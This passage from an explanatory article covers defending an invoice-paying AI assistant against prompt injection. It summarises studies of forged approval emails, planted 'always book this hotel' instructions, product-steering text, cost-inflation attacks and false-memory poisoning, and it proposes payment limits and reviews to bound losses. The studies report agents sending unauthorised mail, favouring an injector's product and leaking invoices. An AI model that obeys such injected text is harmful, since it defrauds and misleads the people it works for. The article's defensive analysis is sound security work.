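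*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) studied attacks that make an available action look authorised. The email assistant it tested could send mail, but the user had asked only for something like a summary. An attacking model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply, often by forging an earlier message in which the user seemed to approve it. With up to 45 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. A rule allowing all replies would have let the assistant send these, but a policy written for the user's request could have forbidden sending mail.

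Two injection classifiers were little help in telling emails that falsely claimed authority from neutral ones. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In one comparison, training against injected commands made the results worse. Meta SecAlign, which had this training, sent an unauthorised reply to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

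Narrowing the task works better here. If the assistant may pay only invoices that match an order and a delivery, the mediator can compare 4,900 euros with the agreed 3,100. Bills with no agreed price, such as those for emergency repairs, can go to staff.

### Steering a choice

When an employee asks the assistant to book a hotel, the policy can fix the city, the dates and a maximum price, but several hotels will usually qualify. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a hotel description that contains the instruction "always book this hotel". A fixed plan doesn't prevent the assistant from following that instruction, because booking a hotel is part of the plan.

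The text doesn't have to contain a command to influence a model. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models choose between two closely matched products, one of which had an extra sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts." They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Six of the sentences led models to choose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the upper end, models would choose a product costing about 243 euros as often as a similar one at 200. Some of this influence may be reasonable, since an expert's recommendation is useful information if it is true.

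Instructions can have a larger effect. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a provider's product information included instructions for an assistant based on GPT-5 to favour that product, connect it with the user's private preferences and offer help with the next steps. The provider never saw those preferences and gained no extra permissions. The rate at which simulated users accepted the product rose by an average of 33.7 to 77.4 percentage points, depending on the test environment. In a separate test, however, they rejected every proposal whose configuration didn't meet their requirements.

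Precise requirements therefore limit what a seller can gain, and a maximum price limits the cost. The company can also have a separate model rate each hotel. A description could then inflate its own hotel's rating but not lower a competitor's. A warning in the system prompt is less dependable. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that praise in a tool's description raised the share of trials in which agents picked it by about 43 percentage points, and that a warning helped only one of five models.

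### Harm through words alone

A mediator that checks tool calls doesn't check whether the assistant's answers are true. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor outside the agent, explicitly excludes harm caused by the agent's response text alone, and Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL does the same. If an injection makes the assistant falsely report that a 50,000-euro machine has arrived, an employee might pay for it through the bank's website, where the assistant's payment limits don't apply.

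Wang and colleagues tested this kind of influence in 25 longer conversations, in which a provider wanted the user to join an event, take on unpaid work or make some other commitment. Simulated users fully agreed in two conversations (8%) without the attack and six (24%) with it. These counts are small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Training a model to resist injections is useful here because there may be no action to block. But the model also has to flag suspicious text for the user, and this training can make it worse at that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails containing known injections and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the injections, but the ordinary Llama model flagged 89.8% of them, while Meta SecAlign, which is trained to resist injections, flagged only 54.6%.

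Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the model cite the passages behind its conclusions, although the user then has to read them. For important facts, the company can avoid relying on a summary. For example, software could show the employee the warehouse's delivery record next to the invoice.

### Stalling the agent and running up its bill

An attacker can use a calendar entry or email to tell an agent to do nothing. The mediator can block a payment but can't make the model propose one. Aljumaily and colleagues exclude this kind of denial of service from their tests. The company can limit the damage with ordinary software that lists unpaid invoices and alerts staff a few days before each is due.

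An attacker can also make the agent do expensive, useless work. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes an attack that plants complex reasoning problems in documents to get a model to solve them. A malicious tool can prolong the work by repeatedly requesting further calls. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the cost of a request by up to 658 times. The agent still completed the user's task, so the user might not notice the attack until they were billed.

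The cost grows quickly because the software sends the whole history back to the model at each step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a simple formula. If the first prompt contains *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, the total input over *N* model calls is

*NP* + *TN*(*N* − 1)/2

With a 2,000-token prompt and 5,000-token results, ten calls use 245,000 input tokens and twenty use 990,000, about four times as many.

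In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the total input in one session reached 14,293 times the input of its first call. The most expensive session cost $3.40, compared with at most 2.5 cents for a harmless one. The company could easily afford one such session, but thousands would be expensive.

A spending limit caps this loss, but an attacker can use up the budget and leave the task unfinished. Limits also interrupt legitimate work. With a fixed limit of 10 cents, the agent completed 13 of 24 test workflows, compared with 22 when the software authorised further spending based on the agent's progress.

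### False memories

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email containing a false claim that the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the false preference might leak every later invoice too.

One study placed a single injection in a tool result and followed its effects through later tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. A basic injection led the agent to pursue the attacker's goal in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Injections optimised for each system raised the range to 9–46%. When memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the highest rate was 5.3%. Even then, with one system, the injection still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

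Models differ greatly in how readily they store false memories. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) got GPT-5.5 to store false memories intended to change its later actions in 91.5% of attempts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 6.5%. Once a false memory was in a model's context during a related task, the six models tested took the attacker's intended action 60–89% of the time, with Sonnet at 60%. A model that rarely stores false memories may therefore still act on one that is already stored.

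Optimised warnings in the system prompt reduced storage to zero for Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Kimi K2.6, they reduced storage of false preferences and beliefs to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the warnings raised the rate to 64.6%.

The mediator checks a payment the same way whether the account number came from today's email or last month's notes, so it would still hold a payment to account B. A rule that allows email only to company addresses would stop the forwarding. But a false preference for one hotel could influence permitted bookings for months. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving memories more freely improves performance on long tasks but exposes the agent to more attacks. The invoice assistant needs little memory of its own, so it could start each day without notes and look up suppliers in the register.

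### The most the company can lose

The payment policy limits the damage from an attack even if nobody can predict how the model will behave. If the assistant can pay at most *D* euros a day and staff review its payments every *r* days, the largest possible loss before a review is

*L* = *D* × *r*

With a daily limit of 10,000 euros and a review every 30 days, the company could lose up to 300,000 euros. Reviewing the payments each day, before the next day's allowance becomes available, reduces the maximum loss to 10,000 euros without requiring a better model or a lower daily limit.

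All the money would go to registered accounts, so the company would at least know which supplier to ask for it back. The daily limit covers genuine and fraudulent payments together, so fraudulent payments could also use it up and delay genuine ones.

The calculation assumes that the register is correct, that the review catches every wrongful payment, and that someone then stops further ones. A reviewer who only checks that each account is registered would repeat the mediator's check and miss an inflated invoice. To catch one, the reviewer has to compare payments with orders and deliveries.

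The company could also cap payments to each supplier at, say, 6,000 euros a month, so that one dishonest supplier could take no more than that between monthly reviews. The mediator would then have to refer legitimate bills above the cap to staff.

This bound covers only payments made by the assistant, not purchases an employee makes after reading a false summary or losses from leaked information. Reviewing outgoing email every day can stop further leaks, but it can't recover a confidential contract that has already left the company. The best way to limit that loss is to restrict which files the assistant can read and where it can send them.

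The company needs the attack success rate to estimate how much it will lose to fraud in a year. If it receives 20 fraudulent invoices a year for 4,200 euros each, and 1% succeed, its expected annual loss is 840 euros. If attackers improve their wording until half succeed, the expected loss rises to 42,000 euros. The maximum loss before a review stays the same, so the company can't use it to estimate how often to expect fraud. Narisetty and colleagues similarly say that models whose resistance weakens with repeated attempts reduce the number of incidents but don't bound them.

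| Decision | Figure that helps |
|---|---|
| Which of two models to use | Their attack success rates in the same tests |
| Whether a filter is worth its false alarms | Attack success with and without the filter |
| How high to set payment limits and how often to review payments | The maximum loss |
| Whether the company could survive a successful attack | The maximum loss |
| How much to set aside for fraud each year | The expected number of successful attacks and the loss from each |

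### Whether to use an agent at all

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security can't tolerate the remaining risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) judges that risk by asking what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to exercise, and whether that authority has limits.

For the invoice assistant, the mediator reduces the worst case from losing everything in the company's bank account to losing 10,000 euros before the daily review. If the company couldn't afford that, it could lower the limit or have the assistant prepare payments for staff to release. Some effects are harder to limit. A daily limit of one deletion would be no help if an agent could delete the only copy of a company's customer records.

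The case for broader use is that models are improving quickly and the people they would replace also make mistakes. In another test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a colleague's email combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised request to write to someone outside the organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for the older GPT-5.2. When the user's instructions required approval for outside messages, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models sent none. Newer models have since replaced all three. A company that kept the restrictions it needed for GPT-5.2 would give up useful work, especially if its staff were no better at spotting fraud.

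Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian nevertheless argue that better judgement can't solve every case. If an honest request and a fraudulent one look identical to the agent after every check it can make, it will act on both with the same probability, *q*. It therefore carries out the fraudulent request with probability *q* and refuses the honest one with probability 1 − *q*, so the two error rates add up to 1 however intelligent the agent is. The same would be true of a person with the same information.

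The researchers acknowledge that the argument doesn't show that such pairs exist in every job, because that depends on what the agent can verify. An order, a delivery record or a phone call to the supplier can distinguish an honest invoice from a fraudulent one. A more capable model may use that evidence better, which is a good reason to give an agent more freedom where the evidence is available and mistakes are tolerable. The company could reasonably let a better model book the trade fair stand with fewer approvals. It would still have little reason to stop comparing accounts with the supplier register, because that check takes almost no effort and provides a fact that the email doesn't contain.
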